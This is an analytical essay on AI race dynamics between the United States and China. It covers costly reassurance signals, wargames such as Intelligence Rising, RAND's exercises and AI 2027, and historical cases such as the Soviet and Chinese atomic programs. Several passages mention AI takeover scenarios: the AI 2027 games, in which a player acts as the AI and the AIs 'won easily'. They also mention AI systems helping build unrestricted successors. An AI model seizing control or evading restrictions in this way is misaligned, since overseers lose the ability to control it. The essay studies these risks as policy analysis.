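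But a deposit that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it affects every kind of costly signal. One speculative solution is to deposit something that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. An aggressive United States might also take its deposit back by force, though the host could destroy it as soon as an attack began.

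Intentions can also shift when leaders leave office or power changes them. If a restrained A has a probability *p* of turning aggressive and breaking its promise, B expects to lose *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> by waiting, so B stays at peace only if *p* is at most *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>, or 30 percent here. A large enough penalty would still restrain the new leaders, but nobody can know in advance how much they will want to dominate.

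Patell and Guest also consider making abuse impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also need to know that there were no secret systems, and that the known ones would not help build successors that lack the restriction.

### Reassuring a rival that is not afraid

The game assumes that A is certain to gain its advantage. Real adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one against them. Each doubt lowers what they expect to lose by waiting, so Patell and Guest think they would be easier to reassure than the game implies. If B thinks A has only a 50 percent chance of gaining the advantage, it will tolerate up to a 60 percent chance that A would abuse it. If B puts A's chance of gaining the advantage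 below 30 percent, it needs no reassurance. If B expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to hold only until then.

However, elaborate reassurance could remove the rival's doubt about a decisive lead, which is what makes it easier to reassure. Take a doubter that sees a 5 percent chance of a decisive lead and an 80 percent chance that the leader would abuse one. Its expected loss is 4 out of 100, so it ignores the project. The leader then deposits chips abroad and limits its own power to strike first with AI-designed weapons. The doubter may well wonder why the leader thinks these measures are needed. Suppose it now puts the chance of a decisive lead at 40 percent and the chance of abuse at 50 percent. Its expected loss rises to 20, which is still too little to justify war but more than the 15 that the laggard lost through sabotage in the earlier example. The measures would have had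 to cut the estimated chance of abuse to 10 percent to keep the expected loss at 4.

Patell and Guest recognize part of this risk. They note that tighter oversight of secret weapons programs could suggest that new AI weapons are coming, and so intensify competition or even provoke a preventive war. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk because such measures are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. This is plausible for changes in oversight but less so for large deposits, because a state would give up that much only if it expected its rival to have something serious to fear.

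Deposits make more sense if the rival is already afraid. A laggard that gives a decisive lead a 50 percent chance, and abuse an 80 percent chance, has an expected loss of 40, so it attacks. If a deposit cuts the chance of abuse to 50 percent, the laggard's expected loss falls to 25 and it stays at peace. The leader therefore needs to know whether its rival is already afraid. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help it find out whether the other side is considering an attack.

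### Hiding the belief

A believer may decide to say nothing. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a similar choice about secret weapons, which a state can reveal for political advantage or conceal to keep them effective in war. States are more likely to reveal a weapon when they doubt that an adversary could counter it. By that logic, a believer should conceal its plans, because a rival has several ways to counter them.

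In the earlier race example, a believer gained 10 by racing alone but ended up 10 worse off if the doubter noticed and caught up. Racing in secret is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. If discovery led to sabotage that left the believer 40 worse off, the chance would have to be below 20 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* says a superintelligence project is unlikely to stay secret. Strict security might also deter talented researchers and concentrate the project so much that a single attack could cripple it.

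A believer that hides its project to avoid a race could also start one, because its rival has to guess at its progress and may guess too high. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had largely driven their own incautious work on the atomic bomb.

If the rival discovers the project, the damage depends partly on how the believer used the time. A believer that tested its systems can at least show the results. One that was racing has shown that it expects a large prize, since it went to the trouble of hiding its work, but has given no sign that it fears the danger. If it then proposes joint restraint, its rival will have good reason to suspect another trick.

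## Wargames, tabletop exercises and scenarios

The models described so far assign each state's beliefs as numbers and calculate what it should do. In a wargame or tabletop exercise, people playing governments and companies have to form those beliefs themselves, under time pressure. In the best-known games about AI, races start easily and governments that fall behind sometimes attack. But the rival sides in these games do not appear to have been told to expect different takeoff speeds, so the games show much more about rivals who both expect a fast takeoff than about rivals when only one does.

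### Intelligence Rising

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues study AI races with Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about states and AI developers. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual format, in which four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and technology companies for four to five hours. In 2024 the game's developers published lessons from 43 games. The companies usually end up racing, and they often stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

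Those attacks are weaker evidence about real governments than they seem. Every player knows that the game is about transformative AI, so a team that falls behind has good reason to expect its rival to gain a decisive lead. In the threshold model, the laggard attacks once it thinks the chance of such a lead is above 30 percent. A player who knows the premise might put the chance at 80 percent. War in a game also does players less harm than a real war would. If they treat it as a third as bad, they will attack at anything above 10 percent. The games do show that people who accept the believer's view think of using force.

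### RAND's exercises

RAND has run more exercises, but with only one side. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend a response to a crisis. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

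The scenario closest to a belief gap is Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Beijing and the company both believe in fast AI progress, and the participants, who play government officials, have to decide whether they agree.

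Participants disagreed, although they had the same briefing. They debated whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were technically credible, and what the United States would lose if China got there first. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's program or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Some favored an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

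If a dozen or so Americans can read one briefing so differently, Washington and Beijing could too. But the exercise can't show how their disagreement would play out, because it had no Chinese team to respond. It also told participants what Beijing had decided, whereas a real government would have to infer this from budgets, speeches and data centers. Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a long period of such ambiguity before AGI is the main source of danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because both sides would know their relative positions. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and states to cut corners. A game could test both ideas by leaving the teams unsure of each other's progress for several turns.

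In another RAND scenario, participants did not know who had caused a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran it four times and found that the right response to one culprit was incompatible with the right response to another. A government watching a rival's AI project has a similar problem, because reassurance that suits a frightened rival may encourage an ambitious one.

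### The AI 2027 exercises

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its team has since run many more games, in which people play governments, AI companies and the AI itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing the AI in one of them in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his character became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful AI. In these games, chance helps determine whether the AI's goals match what people want.

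These rules build in a fast takeoff. A team can play a power that doubts one is coming, but events in the game will soon prove it wrong. One game began about nine months before superintelligence. If each round covers three months, the players have three rounds, or 90 minutes, and a doubter that needs two rounds to change its mind has only one left to act.

Two variants gave one side unusual beliefs about the danger of AI, but not about the speed of takeoff. In the first, the American government was much more worried about losing control of AI, and more competent, than the organizers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other governments and companies acted as the organizers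 expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

One person who played both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks had failed in the first game, the United States could still have raced and probably won, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would have accepted almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second game, China had less computing power and nothing to offer a leader that didn't fear a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thought China could have played more aggressively.

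In simpler race models, either country can match the other's pace, so it makes little difference which one is worried. In these two games, however, only a worried leader could stop the race. Two games are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, convincing Beijing of the danger would achieve little unless Washington was also convinced.

In the Optimal China game, conventional missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. For example, if a month of their output equals 3 percent of the world's computing power and strikes destroy 60 percent of the total, the same output equals 7.5 percent of what remains. An attack meant to end the AI race could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

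### China's late mobilization

In the *AI 2027* scenario itself, China's leader starts as a doubter who prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the party convince him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer, and he begins to nationalize AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent, and the collective gets about half of the country's AI computing power. Most new chips go to a secure site at a nuclear power plant.

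China is still short of chips and about six months behind, so in early 2027 its spies steal the leading American model. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little serious damage because China has already isolated its main data centers, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In this story China, the former doubter, first catches up by theft and does not start a war. It changes its mind about a year and a half before superintelligence arrives, which gives it twice as much time as it had in the Optimal China game.

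Beijing had not visibly mobilized in this way by the scenario's date. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. A secret program is possible, but it would be hard to merge a country's leading laboratories and send most of its new chips to one site without outsiders noticing. At their May summit, the two governments had also agreed to new talks on AI.

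China may be mobilizing later than *AI 2027* assumed. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, written in 2021, correctly predicted export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, though it also got many things wrong. Some readers think *AI 2027* gets too much attention for a scenario told from an American point of view. The exercises don't provide independent support for its account of China, because they helped shape the scenario and share its assumptions about takeoff.

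Chinese-language reports on the scenario tended to focus on the technical forecast. Many left out China, DeepCent and the race with the United States, along with details that made China look weak, such as its shortage of computing power and its reliance on theft. Their readers could learn that some Americans expected superintelligence within a few years without learning that they also expected Beijing to panic and steal a model. An editor might be wary of publishing a story in which the country's leader makes a late and desperate decision, whether or not the technology seems plausible, so the omissions don't show that Chinese editors or officials disbelieved the forecast.

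### Who plays China

Americans usually write China's part in wargames, and often play it too. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead had China played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Its *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, in which members of two House committees played the US government in a cyber crisis set in 2027. Such an agent may reproduce China's past behavior, but it is less likely to show what Chinese leaders would do if they changed their minds about AGI, because the record contains no example of this.

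*Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, organized a simulation in the White House Situation Room in 2022. Officials mapped possible outcomes of an AI arms race with China, including trade wars, armed conflict and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the two sides held different beliefs. CNAS recommends another exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If an American team plays both governments, the exercise will probably show when Americans would strike, but not whether Beijing would expect it.

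### Varying what each side believes

Games can reveal options and misreadings, as with the missile strikes that made Taiwan more important, but they are a poor guide to how often something would happen. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". If six randomly sampled games all ended without an attack, the rate of attacks in such games could still be as high as 39 percent, using the usual 5 percent threshold for a surprising result. In practice the games are not a random sample, because the same organizers choose the players, write the rules and judge the moves.

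Showing what a belief gap does would require a different kind of game, in which organizers brief the teams separately, so that one expects a fast takeoff and the other a slow one, and keep the real speed secret from both. They could then record when the team expecting a slow takeoff changed course, what evidence persuaded it, and whether the other team had expected this. Two teams that can each expect either speed make four pairings, and playing each pairing with a fast and a slow takeoff makes eight versions of the game. Playing each version five times would take 40 games, slightly fewer than the Intelligence Rising developers drew on in 2024. Five games per version would be too few to estimate frequencies, but enough to reveal recurring misunderstandings.

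A survey experiment can isolate the effect of a belief more cleanly. Researchers randomly assign people to read one of two briefings, say one in which a rival's AI is about to give it a decisive lead and one in which AI is spreading gradually. They then ask each person whether he or she would support a strike, a race or a pause. Suppose 35 percent support a strike after the first briefing and 15 percent after the second. Because the briefings were assigned at random, the 20-point difference is an estimate of the effect of reading the first rather than the second. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 points. With 25 officials in each, it would be about 23 points, which is larger than the estimated effect.

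Large samples are much easier to get from the public than from the people who would advise on an attack. Another pair of briefings could give respondents different accounts of what the rival believes, to test whether they are more willing to strike a state seeking dominance than one building the same data centers for business. But respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, about a belief they have just been given, whereas a president would have held a view of AI for years, would hear advisers argue against it, and would have to face the consequences of the war.

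## Historical cases: rivals that dismissed a technology and then mobilised

Some governments have changed their minds about a technology during a war or arms race. The Soviet Union did this with the atomic bomb, and historians can now trace what its leaders knew from year to year. Stalin's intelligence service had a sound report that a bomb was feasible almost four years before he made building one his top priority.

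### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists saw early that a bomb might be possible. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish it.

Other scientists had already tried to interest the army. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov made a last appeal for a military program in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), although leading scientists in Moscow had criticized the idea. In April Vitaly Khlopin reviewed proposals from Maslov's institute and reported, in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* (1941), that neither of two proposed centrifuges could separate enough uranium for practical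 work. The objection was reasonable, since the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

The first strong evidence from abroad arrived in October 1941, when an agent in London passed on a report by a British government committee called MAUD, which concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and take perhaps two or three years to build. Churchill decided to go ahead based on the report, and Roosevelt approved further American work after hearing about it. Nobody in Moscow acted. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap. He distrusted his British agents more than the physics, because their information seemed too good.

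According to The New York Review of Books, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. He sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, as the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* recounts. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It isn't clear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

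Stalin approved a project in September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work on a bomb had reached him. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), in the Wilson Center's digital archive, required the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It did not yet commission a weapon.

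Kurchatov, whom Stalin put in charge, at first doubted that the work could matter before the war ended. Reading the MAUD report in late 1942 changed his mind about feasibility, but he could not get the people or equipment he wanted. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Kurchatov (1944) told Beria that the foreign effort was on a scale never before seen in science and that the Soviet situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Even in May 1945, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had about 1,000, or fewer.

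### Two weeks in August 1945

By the summer of 1945, Stalin knew that a bomb was possible and that the Americans were close to having one. Soviet agents had reported that a plutonium bomb would be tested in July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons, about a quarter of the actual yield. When President Truman mentioned a weapon of unusual destructive force at the Potsdam conference, Stalin showed little reaction, though three Soviet witnesses later recalled him talking privately about speeding up the Soviet project.

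Holloway has found no evidence that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks Hiroshima came as a shock. The bombing showed that the weapon worked, that it was more destructive than Soviet scientists had expected, and that it might help the Americans shape the peace. Stalin already accepted the physics, but after 6 August he thought the weapon mattered more.

On 20 August Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), which created a Special Committee of nine members under Beria. The committee got its own budget and control over every part of the work, from uranium mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia to the bomb itself. No other organization could interfere or even ask for information without special permission. The edict moved the commissar of munitions to the new program and gave Beria ten days to propose which laboratories and factories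 to take over. It also required him to get more intelligence on foreign bombs.

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and left the European part of the country in ruins. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the program:

- about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany
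- more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 in construction
- about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium

The government gave its new weapons laboratory unusual freedom. According to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, it could build without approved plans or cost estimates, and the settlement around it disappeared from published maps. A June 1946 resolution set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for testing a plutonium bomb. To save time, the project's leaders decided to copy the American designs as closely as they could.

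The Soviet bomb project still missed its deadline by almost 20 months. Spies could supply a design but not uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. Later, problems with plutonium production shut down the first production reactor for a year. The test took place on 29 August 1949, four years after the edict. Americans were nonetheless astonished at Kurchatov's speed. On 20 September, before analysts had accepted that the test had happened, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

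Stalin mobilised to prepare for the next great war, which he thought was 20 or 30 years away, and not because he expected an American attack. In public he dismissed the atomic bomb, telling a journalist in 1946 that such weapons were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, while internal documents called it "Problem Number One". Soviet policy was to build a bomb quickly and, until then, to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its monopoly. Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had atomic weapons.

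The physicist Niels Bohr wanted Western leaders to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it and to treat it as a common threat. An American advisory committee also recommended telling him something about the project. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but came to doubt that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common threat. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. A franker statement at Potsdam might have reduced the later mistrust, but Stalin might also have taken it as a threat, since it would have revealed that the Americans had something he lacked.

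### Germany decides against a crash program

Germany started earlier than the Soviet Union but never mobilized. In 1939 the army put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge of a uranium project and drafted leading scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed for a bomb. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists were not serious.

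Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. Some think he understood how to make a bomb and hid it, others that he never worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. Holloway describes a position in between, in which Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never did the calculation properly. The MAUD report, which persuaded officials in London and Washington, never reached Germany. The German project stayed at about 1,000 people, while the Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 at its peak. When the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg, then in British custody, at first refused to believe it.

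The United States had therefore been racing a rival that it wrongly thought was racing too. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb program. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but the project continued. By then the government had spent most of the money and had other uses in mind for the bomb, first against Japan. A government that believes in a technology may likewise find new reasons to pursue it after learning that its rival has doubts.

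Germany's doubts about timing were also fairly sound. The Americans had far more money and their factories weren't being bombed, yet they didn't test their first atomic bomb until about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. A German crash program would probably have taken steel, power and scientists from the war effort and produced nothing in time. Germany's decision not to start one looks like a blunder mainly because the bomb mattered so much afterwards.

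### Mao's paper tiger

In *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong* (1946), Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger and said that the people decided wars, not one or two new weapons. He was fighting a civil war against an American-backed army, so he had good reason to say this publicly whether or not he believed it. Almost a decade later, he ordered China to build its own bomb.

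Mao authorized a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Washington had made nuclear threats against China, and the Nuclear Museum describes the program as largely a response to them. At the meeting where Mao made the decision, physicists showed him a sample of uranium recently found in southwestern China, according to China Brief's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements*. He did not expect to match the American arsenal, but he thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing.

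Mao's public line did not change, so anyone who judged Chinese beliefs from his speeches would have missed the decision. Two weeks after it was made, in *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb*, Mao (1955) told a Finnish ambassador that the weapon could not intimidate China. Three days later, in *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, Premier Zhou (1955) told the State Council that China had to master atomic energy, was far behind, and would rely on Soviet help.

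China mobilised in stages. In April 1956 Mao told party leaders that if they really wanted a bomb, they should cut the military's share of spending and build up the economy (Mao 1956). By July 1958, under official guidelines quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, any other reconstruction projects would "have to take second place". The Soviet Union began to withdraw its help in 1959, and its last nuclear advisers had left by August 1960 (Shen and Xia, *Between Aid and Restriction*). They had already helped to create a nuclear industry, so their departure only delayed the Chinese bomb. China tested one on 16 October 1964, almost ten years after Mao's decision to build one.

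### Attacks the United States considered and rejected

The United States had years in which to attack both of these programs, and some Americans wanted to do so. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear program of any country that was not a firm ally. In 1950 the head of the Air War College told a reporter that he could wipe out the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the Air Force suspended him.

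Truman rejected preventive war, and the practical case for it was weak. The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948, and it knew little about where the Soviet facilities were. It also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. NSC 68, a major policy review of April 1950, estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. President Eisenhower raised the question again in 1953, but his administration had formally ruled out preventive war by early 1955.

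The United States came closer to attacking China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace the debate. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. He mused about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the facilities, and his officials drew up contingency plans for air strikes and discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy also sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested in restraining China together.

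In 1963, Robert Johnson of the State Department made the first thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change and concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia. According to extracts in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he expected much the same problems as before, such as small border wars and support for revolutionaries. He thought the United States would remain far stronger even if China had intercontinental missiles. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had underrated how much an attack on China would discourage other countries from building bombs.

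President Lyndon Johnson did not attack. By September 1964, according to the National Security Archive, his advisers had provisionally ruled out a strike. Burr and Richelson give several reasons. The president wanted to avoid war with China and had an election to fight. The Soviet Union would not join in, and Robert Johnson's work suggested the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had expected China to use plutonium and were startled to learn that the test had used uranium.

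In terms of the threshold model of preventive war, Robert Johnson had lowered his estimates of both the probability that China's bomb would be decisive and the loss if it were. He was right that China would be cautious. The case suggests that doubts about a rival's weapon can help prevent war, but China's bomb was also unlikely to give it a decisive advantage, since the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear facilities during fighting on their border. Historians still don't know whether it meant to carry out the threat.

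### Sputnik and Star Wars

American leaders had ample warning before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A RAND study had predicted in 1946 that a satellite would cause a worldwide reaction comparable to the one caused by the atomic bomb, and both countries had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch one. The Eisenhower administration treated its own satellite as a scientific project that should not interfere with missile development. It chose a new rocket over an army rocket that could probably have reached orbit in 1956.

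After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower said the satellite itself did not worry him at all. Congress, the press and much of the public disagreed, especially after the new American rocket exploded on its launch pad in December. The US Army put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. That year the US government created a defense research agency, now called DARPA, and a civilian space agency, NASA. It also passed an education law that provided about $1 billion, much of it for science and languages.

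The United States caught up quickly because it already had the rocket and only had to decide to use it. But the shock also helped convince many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, the mistaken belief behind the missile race described earlier. Eisenhower had underestimated how the public would react, but he was closer to the truth about the military balance than the people who made him mobilize.

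The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Soviet leaders were alarmed at first, because a perfect shield would have let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. Soviet scientists, including Evgeny Velikhov, argued that the shield was unlikely to work and that defeating it, for example with decoys and extra warheads, would cost far less than building it.

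Moscow approved a large package of missile defense research in 1985, much of it already under way, but never tried to build a shield on the scale of the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Mikhail Gorbachev put more effort into trying to limit SDI through arms control. In 1987 he dropped such limits as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying any weapons in space.

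Soviet leaders risked little by doubting SDI at first because they would have had time to correct a mistake. The United States would have needed many years to launch and test a shield, and the Soviets could have watched it being built. They could also use decoys against an unfinished system as an alternative to copying or attacking it. Nobody has yet identified an equivalent of decoys against a superintelligence.

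### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and that July China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Commentators often call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

The Chinese military took the AlphaGo match very seriously. Elsa Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, found that it had prompted high-level seminars. Although AlphaGo could only play Go, she found that military thinkers saw the match as evidence that AI could help command forces in battle. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", where fighting would become too fast for people to follow.

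Wenquan Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, tested the effect with more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. He used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases into a weighted average that follows the same trend as the case of interest before an event. Any later difference between the two is an estimate of the event's effect. For example, if military AI papers and the comparison group both ran at 100 a year before the AlphaGo match, then rose to 180 and 120, the estimated effect would be 60 papers a year. Xiao found a significant increase after the match, and the texts contained the link to American state power mentioned earlier.

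This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it measures what researchers wrote about. An officer may write about AI because his superiors have become interested, because the topic helps his career, or because he expects AI to transform war. Publications also cost far less than the mines and reactors that showed how Stalin's priorities had changed.

Kania noted that China already produced more AI papers than the United States, had several national plans that covered AI and had set up a national laboratory for deep learning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders were also encouraged by their success with 5G networks. They mainly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as speech recognition, industrial automation and computer vision for surveillance. AlphaGo probably made them hurry, but they could mobilize on this scale while still holding the diffusion view. A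 foreign observer who took the 2017 plan as proof that Beijing expected a fast takeoff would have been mistaken.

### Comparing the cases

The table counts both times from the event in the second column.

| Doubter and technology | What ended the doubt | Time to mobilize | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| China, atomic bomb | American threats, especially in the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in September 1954 | 4 months to a decision, almost 4 years to top priority | 10 years |
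| United States, satellites | Sputnik, October 1957 | 4 to 11 months | Less than 4 months |
| China, AI | AlphaGo, March 2016, though doubt was only partial | 16 months | Almost 9 years, if DeepSeek's model of January 2025 counts |
| Soviet Union, missile shield | Nothing | No matching program | Did not need to |
| Germany, atomic bomb | Hiroshima, after its surrender | Never | Never |

Expert warnings alone rarely led governments to do much. Maslov, Flerov and Kurchatov all failed to get the program they wanted, and RAND's forecast did not make satellites a priority. Governments responded much faster to public demonstrations and threats. The Soviet Union mobilized to build a bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima, but 46 months after the MAUD report reached Moscow.

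How long a country took to catch up depended mostly on what it already had. The United States had a suitable rocket in 1957. The Soviet Union had good physicists and a stolen bomb design but lacked uranium, reactors and factories. China also had to build much of an industrial economy. A state that doubts a fast AI takeoff could therefore stay close behind if it builds chips, power stations and laboratories with skilled staff for ordinary commercial reasons.

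None of the laggards in the table attacked the rival that was ahead, even when the lead was obvious. They built or stole the technology, found a cheaper alternative, or did without. The attacks that officials seriously discussed would have come from a stronger state trying to protect its lead, as the RAND study of preventive attack would predict. But no laggard here believed it was about to lose everything permanently, so these cases don't show what a laggard with that fear would do.

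### Which cases people remember

People remember the atomic bomb and Sputnik because they changed history. Governments also dismiss many technologies that come to little, but few people write books about those decisions. Suppose that governments dismiss 100 technologies and 10 of them turn out to be decisive. If historians remember 9 of these 10 but only 5 of the other 90, then 9 of the 14 remembered dismissals, or 64 percent, will be serious mistakes, compared with 10 percent of all dismissals.

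Some mobilizations responded to threats that never appeared. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The story was false, but it helped supporters of an American nuclear aircraft, a project that cost about $1 billion before Kennedy canceled it in 1961.

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year AI project, called "Fifth Generation", to build computers that could reason. Partly because American officials feared that Japan would dominate computing, the Defense Department spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative over the ten years from 1983. Neither program came close to producing machines with general intelligence. The initiative paid for useful research, but a government that had dismissed the Japanese project would have lost little.

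A second selection effect works in the opposite direction, because every laggard that caught up had a rival that let it do so. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet program, and it let China's test go ahead. If a technology gave its first owner both the power and the will to shut out everyone else, no latecomer would recover, and there would be no such case to study. These cases can show how states behave when a lead turns out to be temporary, but they provide little evidence of how likely a permanent lead is.

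### Whether a latecomer would have time

The atomic bomb gave its first owner a limited advantage for four years. The United States built its arsenal slowly, and even the roughly 170 bombs it had in 1949 did not seem enough to win a war by themselves. A latecomer also knew exactly what it had to achieve. One working bomb would end the monopoly, even if its rival had many more.

A fast takeoff could allow far less time. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in just over half a year. Stalin signed his edict two weeks after Hiroshima, and his government still took ten months to give the weapons laboratory its work plan. If China or the United States mobilized at the same speed after AI had passed human level, it would still be planning when its rival reached superintelligence.

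The lead might also grow while the latecomer organized itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one if more capable AI helps to build its successor. Suppose a takeoff lets each country make ten years of ordinary progress in one year, and the latecomer enters it six months after the leader. The latecomer is then five years of ordinary progress behind. If progress stays at its ordinary pace, the same delay leaves it only six months behind, and it has about as much time as the rivals in the table had.

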